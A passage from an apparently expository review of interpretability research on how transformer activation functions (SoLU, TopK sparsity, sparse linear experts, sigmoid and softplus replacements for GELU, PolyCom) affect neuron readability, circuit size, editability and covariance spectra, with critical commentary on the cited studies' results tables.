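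*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic study, avoided this problem by dividing each neuron's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampling from all of them. A blinded judge scored neurons from a one-layer ReLU model, and the median score was 0, meaning that the judge couldn't even suggest what the neuron represented. This shows that a neuron can score much lower when its weaker activations count, but it doesn't contradict the 35% for SoLU's baselines, since the models and scoring rules were different.

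### Why sparsity may not be enough

Bricken and colleagues also described Anthropic's attempts to prevent superposition by making activations sparse during training. In the most extreme version, each token could activate only one neuron in a layer. This rules out superposition because features can't overlap, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

They explain this with a small example in which a text contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines the next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

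If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it has to choose among three equally likely tokens. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model is always left with two equally likely tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This is the lower loss, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

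This result depends on the loss. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, both arrangements score 0.5. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage of sparse autoencoders, which minimise squared error. They concluded that changing the architecture could not produce language models in which every neuron has a single meaning.

The example also depends on having too few neurons. With four, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. Real text presumably contains more useful features than any layer has neurons, so the pressure for features to share neurons won't disappear, but it should weaken as the layer gets wider.

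Researchers still disagree about whether neurons with a single meaning help or hurt a model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites one study in which performance improved as neurons became less specialised and another in which specialisation was associated with greater capacity.

SoLU never became common, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), so methods that work only on SoLU models are of limited use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the LayerNorm problem as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one layer, for example by setting most of its weights to zero. That approach produces compact circuits, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it reduces capability and is hard to scale.

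### Only eight neurons at a time

A more direct way to deal with weak activations is to set them to exactly zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in a five-layer language model. Each feedforward layer applies ReLU, keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Some sparse autoencoders use the same TopK rule, but here it is part of the language model itself. Normalisation can't restore a spread-out feature that the layer has set to zero.

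They also made the layers very wide, with 8,192 neurons for a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the passages that activated that neuron most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

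| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement came from sparsity, not from the extra neurons. The test sampled the passages that activated a neuron in proportion to how strongly they activated it, so it gives more weight to strong activations. This is still better than using only the strongest examples.

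The sparse model's neurons were easier to understand, but it needed eight times as many of them to match the loss of an ordinary model, and it still had to compute all 8,192 pre-activations to find the largest eight. Korznikov and colleagues compared 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity, and estimated that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a model about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

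They then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the sparse layer's output with a normalised error of 0.078, but each of its neurons drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron, for example, combined predictions of body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. So a layer with mixed neurons can compute nearly the same function as a layer with readable ones.

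The features in this model are fairly simple, such as ones for planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model of this size is too small to have features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge. They also trained every model from the same random seed.

### Sparse hidden states

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied the TopK rule to the hidden states passed between blocks instead of to the neurons inside the feedforward layer. The model keeps only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, which gives the residual stream the privileged basis it normally lacks. A hidden state then looks like the output of a TopK sparse autoencoder, with no need to train one afterwards.

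Training worked better when the model started out dense and became sparse gradually over the first 20% of training, and when the last two blocks stayed dense throughout. The largest models had 24 layers and about a billion parameters, and all of them were trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The table compares the 24-layer models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

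| Width | Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Dense | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| 1,024 | TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| 2,048 | Dense | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 35.1% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the narrower TopK model's accuracy as "largely on par" with the baseline. That is hard to reconcile with the results on ARC-Easy, where the TopK models do only a little better than guessing on school science questions that mostly have four possible answers. They are also near chance on HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a passage. Their results are much closer to the baseline's on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

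The wide TopK model scores 33% on ARC-Easy, compared with 56% for the narrow dense one, even though its perplexity is slightly lower. Either sparse hidden states damage something that perplexity barely measures, or there was a problem with the evaluation.

The evidence for readable neurons is also weaker than it first appears. Takahashi and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each neuron's average activation spreads over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. It was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers. In the dense models, it started at about 9.4 and ended between 8 and 9. But setting most activations to zero tends to lower entropy whether or not the tokens that still activate the neuron have anything in common.

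The second measure was meant to address this by comparing the meanings of the tokens that activate a neuron most. It measures how much similarity varies across all pairs of these tokens. Sparse layers scored lower here too, at 3.0 to 3.7 instead of 4.3 to 4.4. However, tokens that are all equally unrelated would also score low, so the measure can't establish that a neuron has one meaning.

Interventions provide better evidence. Adding a constant to a neuron labelled "science" made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about scientists. Doing the same to a "number" neuron produced a jumble of number words. These neurons clearly influence the output, but Takahashi and colleagues chose the examples by hand and didn't run this test on neurons from a dense model.

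One advantage that doesn't depend on these measures is that each coordinate of the hidden state keeps its identity during training, so researchers can follow it without matching features between separately trained autoencoders. During the first thousand training steps, for example, coordinate 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but it later did so in nearly every layer.

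### Linear neurons behind a sparse gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removed the elementwise activation function altogether. In this design, a small gating network scores a large pool of neurons for each token and selects the highest scorers. Leaving out some details, the layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,(x \cdot v_i)\,o_i$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of selected neurons, $g_i(x)$ is the score of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ and $o_i$ are its read and write directions. The full layer has 16 such groups, each of which selects eight neurons, so up to 128 are active for any token. In the largest models, this is less than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters.

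Schug calls the neurons linear because the output is a linear function of the input when the scores are fixed. But the scores are also linear in $x$, so each selected neuron multiplies two projections of the input, as a bilinear neuron does. The layer is therefore a bilinear layer in which a TopK rule selects the active neurons.

Unlike the TopK language models, this design didn't reduce performance. Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with several kinds of feedforward layer, including GELU, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers. At equal computation, the sparse linear neurons improved perplexity across the budgets tested. However, they need far more parameters for the same computation. Equal computation also doesn't mean equal training time, because current chips are much better suited to dense layers.

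Schug also tested whether adding an activation function would help. The ablation used models with 1.2 billion parameters and applied each candidate function to the projection $x \cdot v_i$.

| Function applied to $x \cdot v_i$ | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

All three functions made the model worse. Schug concludes that selecting neurons provides enough nonlinearity on its own. A likely reason is that ReLU turns off a selected neuron whenever its projection is negative, which wastes one of the few selected places. GELU suppresses negative projections less, and Swish less still at moderate values, which matches the order of the results.

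The ablation is consistent with Shazeer's comparison, in which adding ReLU to a bilinear layer made almost no difference, because the two experiments restrict different projections. Shazeer applied the ReLU to the gate and left the other projection unrestricted, so a neuron could still push the residual stream in either direction. In Schug's layer, the TopK rule already controls the gate, and the added function restricts the other projection.

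To study interpretability, Schug used a much smaller four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Since the scores determine which neurons process a token and how strongly, tokens with similar scores go through similar computations. In a plot of these scores, punctuation marks formed clusters, and characters' names appeared close to pronouns. For the word "dog" in a new sentence, the closest matches in other stories included words for other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection.

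Schug then tested whether the selected neurons help the model recall facts, using prompts such as "The turtle was", which should continue with "slow". Replacing one prompt's scores with those from a prompt about a different noun moved the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was moderate and was larger at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reads the noun. These tests changed whole groups of neurons at once and did not include an ordinary model for comparison, so it is still unclear whether the individual neurons are easier to understand.

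## What changes when a small language model's activation function is replaced?

SoLU and the TopK models make neurons compete or switch off. Oskin tested a milder change, replacing GELU with a function whose output always rises with its input. Oskin argues that a neuron's weights already show which inputs drive it, but GELU changes the order of those inputs.

### Where GELU runs backward

A neuron's pre-activation is a dot product with its read direction, so the weights determine which inputs raise it. The rest of the model receives only the activation. If the activation function is strictly increasing, the input with the highest pre-activation also gives the highest activation, and so on down the list. GELU breaks this rule. Its slope is

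$$\Phi(z) + z\,p(z)$$

where $p$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The first term is always positive, the second is negative for negative $z$, and they cancel at about −0.75. Below that point the slope is negative. The table compares GELU with three of the functions in the study, including softplus, which is $\log(1+e^z)$.

| Pre-activation | GELU | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
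| −2 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −0.75 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

When the pre-activation rises from −2 to −0.75, sigmoid and softplus rise too, ReLU stays at zero, and GELU falls from −0.05 to −0.17. This difference matters because many pre-activations are in the region where GELU falls. In three trained GELU models, Oskin found that 59.8% to 62.0% of all pre-activations were below the turning point, at about −0.75.

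The dip is shallow, though. GELU never goes below −0.17, while its positive outputs can be any size, so the reversal mostly affects inputs that barely activate the neuron. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that these small outputs matter to the model, and that researchers have neglected them by concentrating on large positive activations. If they are right, the dip is part of how a GELU model computes, and removing it could change more than the model's readability.

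### Six versions of one model

The baseline uses the GPT-2 small architecture without bias terms, and has 12 layers with 3,072 GELU neurons each. Oskin then trained versions that replaced GELU with sigmoid, softplus or ReLU. One of the two sigmoid versions had a small extra loss term that pushed activations towards 0 or 1. Each training run made one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages totalling about 9 billion tokens.

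The sixth version uses *set operators*. Each neuron has two read directions, and a sigmoid turns each projection into a number between 0 and 1. Calling these numbers $A$ and $B$, the neuron adds

$$A B\, o_1 + A(1-B)\, o_2$$

to the residual stream. If $A$ detects French text and $B$ detects numbers, the neuron writes $o_1$ for a number in a French text and $o_2$ for anything else in a French text. It is a relative of the gated neuron, since it multiplies two functions of the input. These layers have half as many neurons, which keeps the parameter count equal. They also had an extra training objective that prescribes how closely each layer's state should point towards the final prediction. Earlier attempts to build whole models this way, without that objective, had diverged.

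All five replacement versions also squash the values that attention heads collect from other positions into the range from 0 to 1, which the baseline GELU model does not do. This additional difference complicates several of the results below.

The next table covers the runs that trained successfully. LAMBADA is the last-word test from the TopK comparison.

| Version | Successful runs | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
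|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 5 of 8 | 19.00–19.65 | 24.8–27.4% |
| Sigmoid | 5 of 8 | 19.30–19.40 | 24.3–27.4% |
| Softplus | 8 of 8 | 19.28–19.78 | 22.4–26.9% |
| Set operators | 8 of 8 | 19.23–19.43 | 23.4–27.4% |

Oskin treats these four versions as equal in quality because their ranges overlap, but allows that replacing GELU may make the model slightly worse. A perplexity increase of about 1% seems more likely than no increase, since four of the five GELU runs scored 19.10 or lower and every run of the other three versions scored 19.23 or higher.

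ReLU did clearly worse than the other versions, with about 10% higher perplexity and a LAMBADA accuracy of only 20.8% to 21.9%. Oskin attributes this to ReLU discarding information about negative inputs. But losing that information can't always do this much harm, because Shazeer's ReLU and GELU models finished with almost the same loss, and so did much larger models in *ReLU Strikes Back*. Something else in this set-up, perhaps the squashed attention values, may make the loss of information more harmful.

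*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) independently supports the claim that switching to a strictly increasing activation function can do little harm to performance. It replaced GPT-2's GELU with Leaky ReLU and found essentially no degradation on OpenWebText, although that model also had modified attention.

### Can the weights name a neuron's inputs?

Oskin's main test compares two lists of tokens for each neuron. The first list comes from the weights. Oskin puts each candidate token at a fixed position in 16 texts, averages the vectors that reach the feedforward layer, and scores the token by the dot product of this average with the neuron's read direction. This requires running the model but not training anything. The second list comes from the neuron's behaviour. Oskin inserts the same tokens into 16 different texts and ranks them by the neuron's average activation.

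The candidates are 512 frequent tokens. If $P_K$ and $A_K$ are the top $K$ tokens on the two lists, the agreement score is

$$\frac{|P_K \cap A_K|/K \;-\; K/512}{1 - K/512}$$

averaged over neurons and multiplied by 100. Identical lists score 100, random ones score 0 on average, and a negative score is worse than chance.

| Version | Top 8 | Top 256 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9 | −9.5 |
| Sigmoid | 78.0 | 82.4 |
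| Softplus | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Set operators | 78.8 | 82.8 |

From a GELU neuron's weights, one can identify nearly five of its eight strongest inputs but only about 116 of the top 256, fewer than the 128 expected from picking tokens at random. From a sigmoid neuron's weights, one can identify about six of the top eight and 233 of the top 256. Noise doesn't explain GELU's poor result on the top 256, because behavioural lists of 256 tokens from two separate sets of texts agree at 69.6.

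The shape of the decline fits the diagnosis. A GELU neuron's strongest inputs have positive pre-activations, where the function rises, but longer lists have to include tokens from the range where it falls as its input increases. Sigmoid and softplus score almost the same even though only sigmoid is bounded, so preserving the order of inputs seems to be what matters here.

In a second experiment, Oskin isolated the function's effect by recording the pre-activations of trained GELU models and changing only the function applied to them before averaging. The average pre-activation served as the prediction. With GELU, agreement with this prediction was 67 for the top 8 and 55 for the top 32. With sigmoid or softplus, it was between 96 and 99 regardless of list length.

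Those models still had the same features in the same directions and computed them in the same way, but the score rose by 30 to 40 points. The weights of a GELU neuron therefore contain a good ranking of what raises its pre-activation, but they don't directly rank what raises its output.

ReLU's score depends heavily on how one combines the texts. If one ranks the tokens within each text and then averages the ranks, ReLU scores highest, at 75.6 to 79.5 for the top 8. If one averages the activations, it scores below GELU. In a version of the test with 256 candidates, ReLU scored 51 for the top 8 and 14 for the top 128, while GELU scored 60 and −12, and sigmoid 74 and 68. Oskin's conclusion that ReLU improves readability but reduces accuracy holds only if one averages the ranks.

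A person with a more accurate list of a sigmoid neuron's inputs may still not be able to say what they have in common. Oskin measured how much of a neuron's response went to tokens with similar embeddings, such as names of places. The share was 28% for both GELU and sigmoid, and 39% for softplus and set operators. The list for one typical sigmoid neuron includes "city", "country" and "school" but also "enough" and "asked".

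### Failed runs look readable

The three GELU runs that failed to train properly scored higher than the five good ones, reaching 40.7 to 49.2 for the top 8 with averaged ranks. Sigmoid showed the same pattern, with failed runs scoring 73.4 to 79.3 and good ones 66.6 to 71.1.

Oskin explains this with the participation ratio, which roughly counts how many directions carry the variance of a layer's inputs. In the first five layers, the ratio averaged 98 to 107 for the good GELU runs but only 30 to 46 for the failed ones. A neuron's behaviour is easier to predict when its inputs vary less. In two failed runs, one layer collapsed to about one or two directions.

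The readability of sigmoid models doesn't seem to come from representing less, since the good sigmoid runs had slightly higher participation ratios than the GELU runs, up to 114. But participation ratio doesn't fully explain the scores, because one failed sigmoid run had a healthy ratio and still scored above all the good ones.

### Smaller circuits, by most counts

Oskin also asked how many of the model's components account for a single prediction. The components are the 36,864 feedforward neurons and 9,216 attention *channels*, each of which is one coordinate of what an attention head collects. A token's final score is the sum of their contributions and a direct contribution from the embeddings. Many contributions cancel, so the count depends heavily on the method. Adding signed contributions from the largest down, 53 components are enough to reach 90% of the GELU model's net total, but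 reaching 90% of the absolute total, which ignores signs, takes 23,971 components.

The table uses the signed count. The second column comes from finding the earlier components that supply 90% of each neuron's pre-activation, then repeating this for the neurons among them until no new ones appear. This count includes attention channels, but the search stops at them. The third column gives the number of top contributors whose removal changes the prediction, and the last gives the size of the smallest set found that can produce the prediction when everything else at that position is set to zero. All figures are medians over confident predictions.

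| Version | Direct | Traced back | Enough to break it | Enough to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 736 | 13 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | 34 | 99 | 4 | 12 |
| Sigmoid, no extra term | 26 | 122 | 3 | 15 |
| Softplus | 36 | 123 | 5 | 10 |
| ReLU | 32 | 182 | 5 | 13 |
| Set operators | 36 | 120 | 5 | 21 |

The replacement models have smaller circuits on the first three counts, and the difference is by far the largest when the connections are traced back. The direct counts vary widely between runs, from 45 to 107 for GELU and from 9 to 44 for sigmoid, so the two ranges nearly overlap. A small circuit can also be a bad sign. In the worst failed GELU run, a single component accounted for 90% of a typical prediction.

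On the last count the order reverses, and GELU needs the fewest components. One likely reason is that sigmoid neurons and squashed attention values rest at 0.5, so setting thousands of them to zero removes a background that the replacement models normally have. Oskin ran another search that filled in the missing components with the output of a fixed linear map, fitted to predict each layer's state from the previous one, and GELU needed 18 components while sigmoid needed only 4. The claim that order-preserving functions give smaller circuits therefore depends partly on what fills in for the missing components.

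### What the models will let an editor do

If a neuron's weights describe what it does, editing the neuron should have predictable effects. The simplest edit multiplies its activation at one position. This edit affected the tokens favoured by the neuron's own write direction more than those favoured by the write directions of other edited components in 97% of cases for GELU and 100% for sigmoid.

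A stronger edit adds a chosen token's embedding to a neuron's write direction, so that the neuron promotes that token whenever it is active. In two GELU models, the largest gains in the token's logit were 3.3 and 3.9, and strengthening the edit further only did more damage elsewhere. Gains reached 6.3 to 9.3 in sigmoid and softplus models and 10.1 to 14.3 with set operators. For the same gain, the replacement models usually suffered less damage, although the worst sigmoid run did worse than the better GELU run. Oskin suggests that a GELU neuron is harder to edit this way because it has several unrelated functions.

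The results are very different when the edit adds a new association, making the model predict token B after token A by rewriting one neuron it hardly uses. The edit sets the neuron's read direction to the layer's average input for A and its write direction to the one that raises B's logit. In the GELU model, B typically went from rank 578 to rank 1 after A and stayed near rank 780 elsewhere, while the loss on other text rose by 0.25%.

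Oskin counted an edit as successful if B reached the top ten after A, didn't rise elsewhere, and the loss increased by less than 10%. In the first round of tests, 32% of edits to GELU neurons succeeded, while no edits succeeded in any replacement model. A sigmoid neuron's activation is never exactly zero, so an edited neuron promotes B everywhere. A ReLU neuron's activation can be zero, but the ReLU neurons had much weaker outputs, so the edit had to be strong enough to damage the model.

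Two repairs help. One subtracts a threshold from the edited neuron's pre-activation, so the neuron stays nearly off unless A is present. The other adjusts the write directions of other neurons in the layer to cancel the constant signal that the edited neuron still emits. The table shows success rates from a second round of tests.

| Version | No repair | Threshold | Cancellation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
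| GELU | 25% | 75% | 32% | 67% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| Softplus | 0% | 1% | 9% | 27% |
| ReLU | 1% | 8% | 16% | 36% |
| Set operators | 0% | 6% | 5% | 33% |

Even with both repairs, the replacement models accept about half as many edits as the GELU model, which does better still with the threshold alone. GELU's advantage comes from the same dip that makes its weights hard to read. Its output is slightly negative for inputs just below zero, so any remaining signal pushes B down where B isn't wanted. The other functions can't produce negative outputs, so any remaining signal pushes B up. Leaky ReLU would be interesting to test because it also goes slightly negative but is strictly increasing.

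Edits that add a conditional fact, such as "say B after A, but only if C occurred in the last 48 tokens", succeeded about as often in the GELU model as in the set-operator model, whose design seems suited to them. With an attention channel added to carry the information about C, 31 of 90 edits succeeded in the set-operator model. Oskin built the same circuit in the GELU model, using one read direction and a threshold, and 28 of 90 succeeded. The GELU version also separated texts with C from texts without it far more sharply. The set-operator design's second read direction mainly helped to confine the edit to the right positions.

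### Was the activation function responsible?

The versions differ in both their activation function and whether their attention values are squashed, though Oskin repeatedly describes the activation function as the only difference. A GELU model with squashed values would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

For the agreement score, the other evidence mostly rules out squashing as the sole cause of the flat curves. The ReLU model also has squashed values, but its score still falls as the list gets longer. The gap also appears within a single GELU model when only the function applied before averaging changes.

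ReLU isn't strictly increasing, yet the ReLU model's circuits shrank almost as much as those of the other replacement models, so preserving the order of every input can't be necessary for smaller circuits. Squashed attention is at least as good a candidate explanation, since all the replacement models have it and the baseline doesn't.

The squashing also seems to cause problems. Oskin applied the agreement test to attention channels, using 256 candidate tokens. The channels' top-8 score was 84 in the GELU model, 65 in the sigmoid model and 52 in the ReLU model. New associations also failed in the attention channels of the sigmoid, softplus and ReLU models, even after cancellation, because the squashed values barely changed when the right token appeared. Replacing only the feedforward activation function might avoid these problems.

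The test may have been unfair to GELU. Averaged ranks favour strictly increasing functions by construction, as discussed earlier. Averaged activations are fairer, but a strictly increasing function still doesn't change the order of the tokens within any one text, so a high score is not surprising. It took training new models to show that networks with these functions still learn about equally well and that their weights still predict their pre-activations.

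Measures that don't depend on matching two rankings give less consistent results. Oskin counted the neurons whose response was more concentrated on a few tokens than that of 95% of random directions in the same layer. By this measure, 38% of GELU neurons were selective, compared with 64% to 70% in the replacement models. The replacements include ReLU, so preserving order again doesn't explain the difference.

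In another test, Oskin described each component by the tokens that its upstream connections carry, then checked whether the description included a token that activates the component. Among components that promote the predicted token, descriptions for GELU succeeded 4.6 times as often as random ones. The ratio was 4.9 for sigmoid, 3.7 for softplus and 3.0 for ReLU. It was 10 for set operators, but based on only 42 components. If order preservation improved readability in general, softplus should have beaten GELU in this test too.

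### Twelve outside models

The same methods carried over well when Oskin applied them to twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Tracing a prediction back reached 1.1% to 3.4% of a model's components, with no trend by model size, and the smallest sets that could produce a prediction had 2 to 16 components.

These models can't test the main claim, because none of them uses sigmoid or softplus. They do provide a check on ReLU through OPT-125M, the only one that uses it. Its closest comparison is GPT-2, which is about the same size but uses GELU. In the table, "cancellation" is the unsigned component count divided by the signed component count.

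| Model | Activation | Cancellation | Traced back | Selective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's baseline | GELU | 452× | 736 | 38% |
| Oskin's ReLU version | ReLU | 98× | 182 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | GELU | 264× | 984 | 22% |
| OPT-125M | ReLU | 106× | 700 | 11% |

In both pairs, the ReLU model has much less cancellation, and OPT has the least of all twelve models. The other two differences don't carry over to OPT, whose full circuits are only modestly smaller than GPT-2's and which has the smallest share of selective neurons of any model in the study. OPT and GPT-2 also differ in training data and other details, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, it adds to the suspicion that something other than ReLU made Oskin's ReLU model so much more compact and selective than the baseline.

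Most of the outside models have gated layers, where a neuron's output can be strongly negative. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative values. A component with a negative value promotes the tokens that its write direction points away from. When Oskin ignored the sign, amplifying these components moved the expected tokens in only 4% and 11% of cases. Accounting for the sign raised the success rate over all components to 96% and 97%.

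A strictly increasing activation function wouldn't make a gated neuron order-preserving, because the neuron multiplies the function's output by a second projection, which can be negative. When that projection is −2, raising a SwiGLU neuron's gate input from 1 to 3 lowers its output from −1.46 to −5.72. Replacing Swish with a sigmoid, which is strictly increasing, wouldn't remove this reversal.

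## How much of the hidden layer do different nonlinearities use?

Oskin's tests mostly describe one neuron or one prediction at a time. Researchers can also study the hidden layer as a whole by measuring how many of its dimensions the activations use. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, the activation vectors could spread across all 3,072 dimensions or stay close to a single line.

### Counting directions

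To measure this, one records the hidden vectors $h_n$ for $N$ tokens, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_n (h_n-\mu)(h_n-\mu)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its direction. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the covariance *spectrum*. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the share $p_i$ of the variance in each direction. The participation ratio (PR) and the spectral entropy (SE) each summarise these shares in one number:

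$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The participation ratio is 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and $D$ when $D$ directions share it equally. The exponential of the spectral entropy has the same range, so it is also a count of directions.

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, which can be −1, 0 or 1, and two neurons have pre-activations $x$ and $-x$. The three pre-activation vectors lie on a line. The table shows what happens to them.

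| Function | Hidden vectors | Shares | PR | exp(SE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | (−0.16, 0.84), (0, 0), (0.84, −0.16) | 0.87, 0.13 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| ReLU | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Plain square | (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

ReLU and GELU bend the line, so the points span two dimensions. The square folds the line in half, which loses the sign of $x$ but adds no dimension. ReLU raises the participation ratio by 60% even though the layer still represents only $x$, so a higher participation ratio doesn't mean that a layer represents more features.

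The two summaries can differ a lot. If one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4 and the exponential of the entropy is 20. The participation ratio depends mostly on the few strongest directions, while the entropy also depends on the many weak ones.

### GELU and ReLU in GPT-2

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) tracked these quantities before and after the activation function throughout training. Their main models used the GPT-2 architecture with 125 million parameters and were trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. The pre-activations varied mostly along a few directions, and both GELU and ReLU spread the variance more widely by raising it along directions that the layer had barely used. The bend in the toy example does the same thing on a much smaller scale.

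The spread settled earlier in the ReLU model, while in the GELU model it grew more slowly but ended higher, with a median participation ratio of about 1,000 across layers of 3,072 neurons. The GELU model also had a slightly lower perplexity (2.714 vs. 2.774). Jha and Reagen suggest that GELU's smoothness lets the model explore a broader subspace. But in the toy example, where both functions receive the same pre-activations, ReLU spreads the variance more than GELU. GELU's higher final spread may therefore come more from the weights the model learned when using it than from the shape of the function.

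The ranking also reversed in an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier with feedforward layers but no attention. ReLU gave a higher participation ratio than GELU in the measured layers. The four tested combinations of activation functions scored between 66.96% and 67.86%, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which was best.

Other design choices had effects at least as large. Moving normalisation from before each layer to after it cut the GELU model's median participation ratio from about 1,000 to 240. When Jha and Reagen removed normalisation, GELU barely changed the spectrum in the first six layers, while ReLU multiplied the participation ratio in the first two layers by about 20 to 300. ReLU then had lower perplexity than GELU, 2.988 compared with 3.223. How the two functions rank therefore depends on the rest of the network.

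Models that used more directions usually had lower losses. Across eight hidden widths, the correlation between final participation ratio and perplexity was −1.00 for GELU and −0.97 for ReLU. But a wider layer has more directions to use and more parameters, so one would expect a strong correlation anyway. Among models without normalisation layers, one way of constraining the feedforward weights gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.122, while another gave a ratio of about 200 and a lower perplexity of 3.000.

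The participation ratio is also sensitive to sampling. Computing it on only half the tokens in a batch changed its value after the activation function by 30%, so small differences between activation functions are hard to interpret.

### Wider layers mostly fill the tail

In an earlier study, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) varied the hidden width of Llama-style models with SwiGLU from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. These are the medians across layers for the model with 130 million parameters.

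| Hidden width | PR | exp(SE) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 14 | 135 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 525 |
| 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 |

With eight times as many neurons, the exponential of the entropy grew about ninefold, while the participation ratio grew less than fourfold. The extra neurons mostly added weak directions. The same pattern appeared in models with 70 and 250 million parameters, although the participation ratios were noisy.

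The difference between the 32 here and the 1,000 in the GELU model doesn't show that SwiGLU uses far fewer dimensions, because one model learned from web text and the other from Python code, and their architectures differ in several ways besides gating. The next section covers how gating affects how evenly a layer spreads its variance. In the study's one direct comparison of gate functions, GPT-2 models with GEGLU and SwiGLU had nearly the same perplexity, at 14.07 and 14.05.

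### Equal spectra, different features

Suppose one layer represents "this text is French" and "this token is a number" along two perpendicular directions, with equal variance. Another layer represents "this text is about music" and "this token is a verb" in the same way. Both layers have a participation ratio of 2, but they share no features.

The participation ratio can also change while the features stay the same. If the French feature in the first layer becomes twice as strong, the variance along its direction quadruples, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.47. Superposition complicates the count further, because three equally strong, independent features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane also give a participation ratio of 2.

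Rotating the hidden vectors leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so a spectrum can't show whether features line up with neurons. Oskin's successful GELU and sigmoid models had similar participation ratios, but they could still have learned different features.

### Polynomial activations with lower loss

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Composition Activations*, designed activation functions from powers up to the third. They called the family PolyCom and tested two versions:

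$$\text{PolyReLU}(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i \max(0,z)^i, \qquad \text{PolyNorm}(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i\,\frac{x^i}{\|x^i\|_2}$$

PolyReLU acts on one pre-activation $z$ at a time. It is ReLU when $a_1 = 1$ and the other coefficients are zero, and squared ReLU when $a_2 = 1$ and the others are zero. PolyNorm acts on the whole vector of pre-activations $x$. It raises each entry to the power $i$ to get $x^i$, then divides $x^i$ by its norm, which keeps the cubes from growing too large. Training adjusts the coefficients, with $a_0$ starting at zero and the others at one third.

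With these starting values, PolyNorm turns the pre-activations (−1, 2) into about (−0.11, 0.95). Doubling both pre-activations gives the same result, because the division cancels any change of scale. Neither PolyReLU nor PolyNorm is a polynomial in the input, because PolyReLU keeps ReLU's threshold and PolyNorm, like SoLU, divides by a quantity that depends on every neuron in the layer. They therefore lack the fixed coefficients that make a bilinear layer easy to analyse from its weights.

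Zhuo and colleagues trained models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Like Shazeer, they cut SwiGLU's hidden width by a third.

| Activation | Training loss | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.21 | 3.26 | 57.2% |
| GELU | 2.20 | 3.24 | 57.0% |
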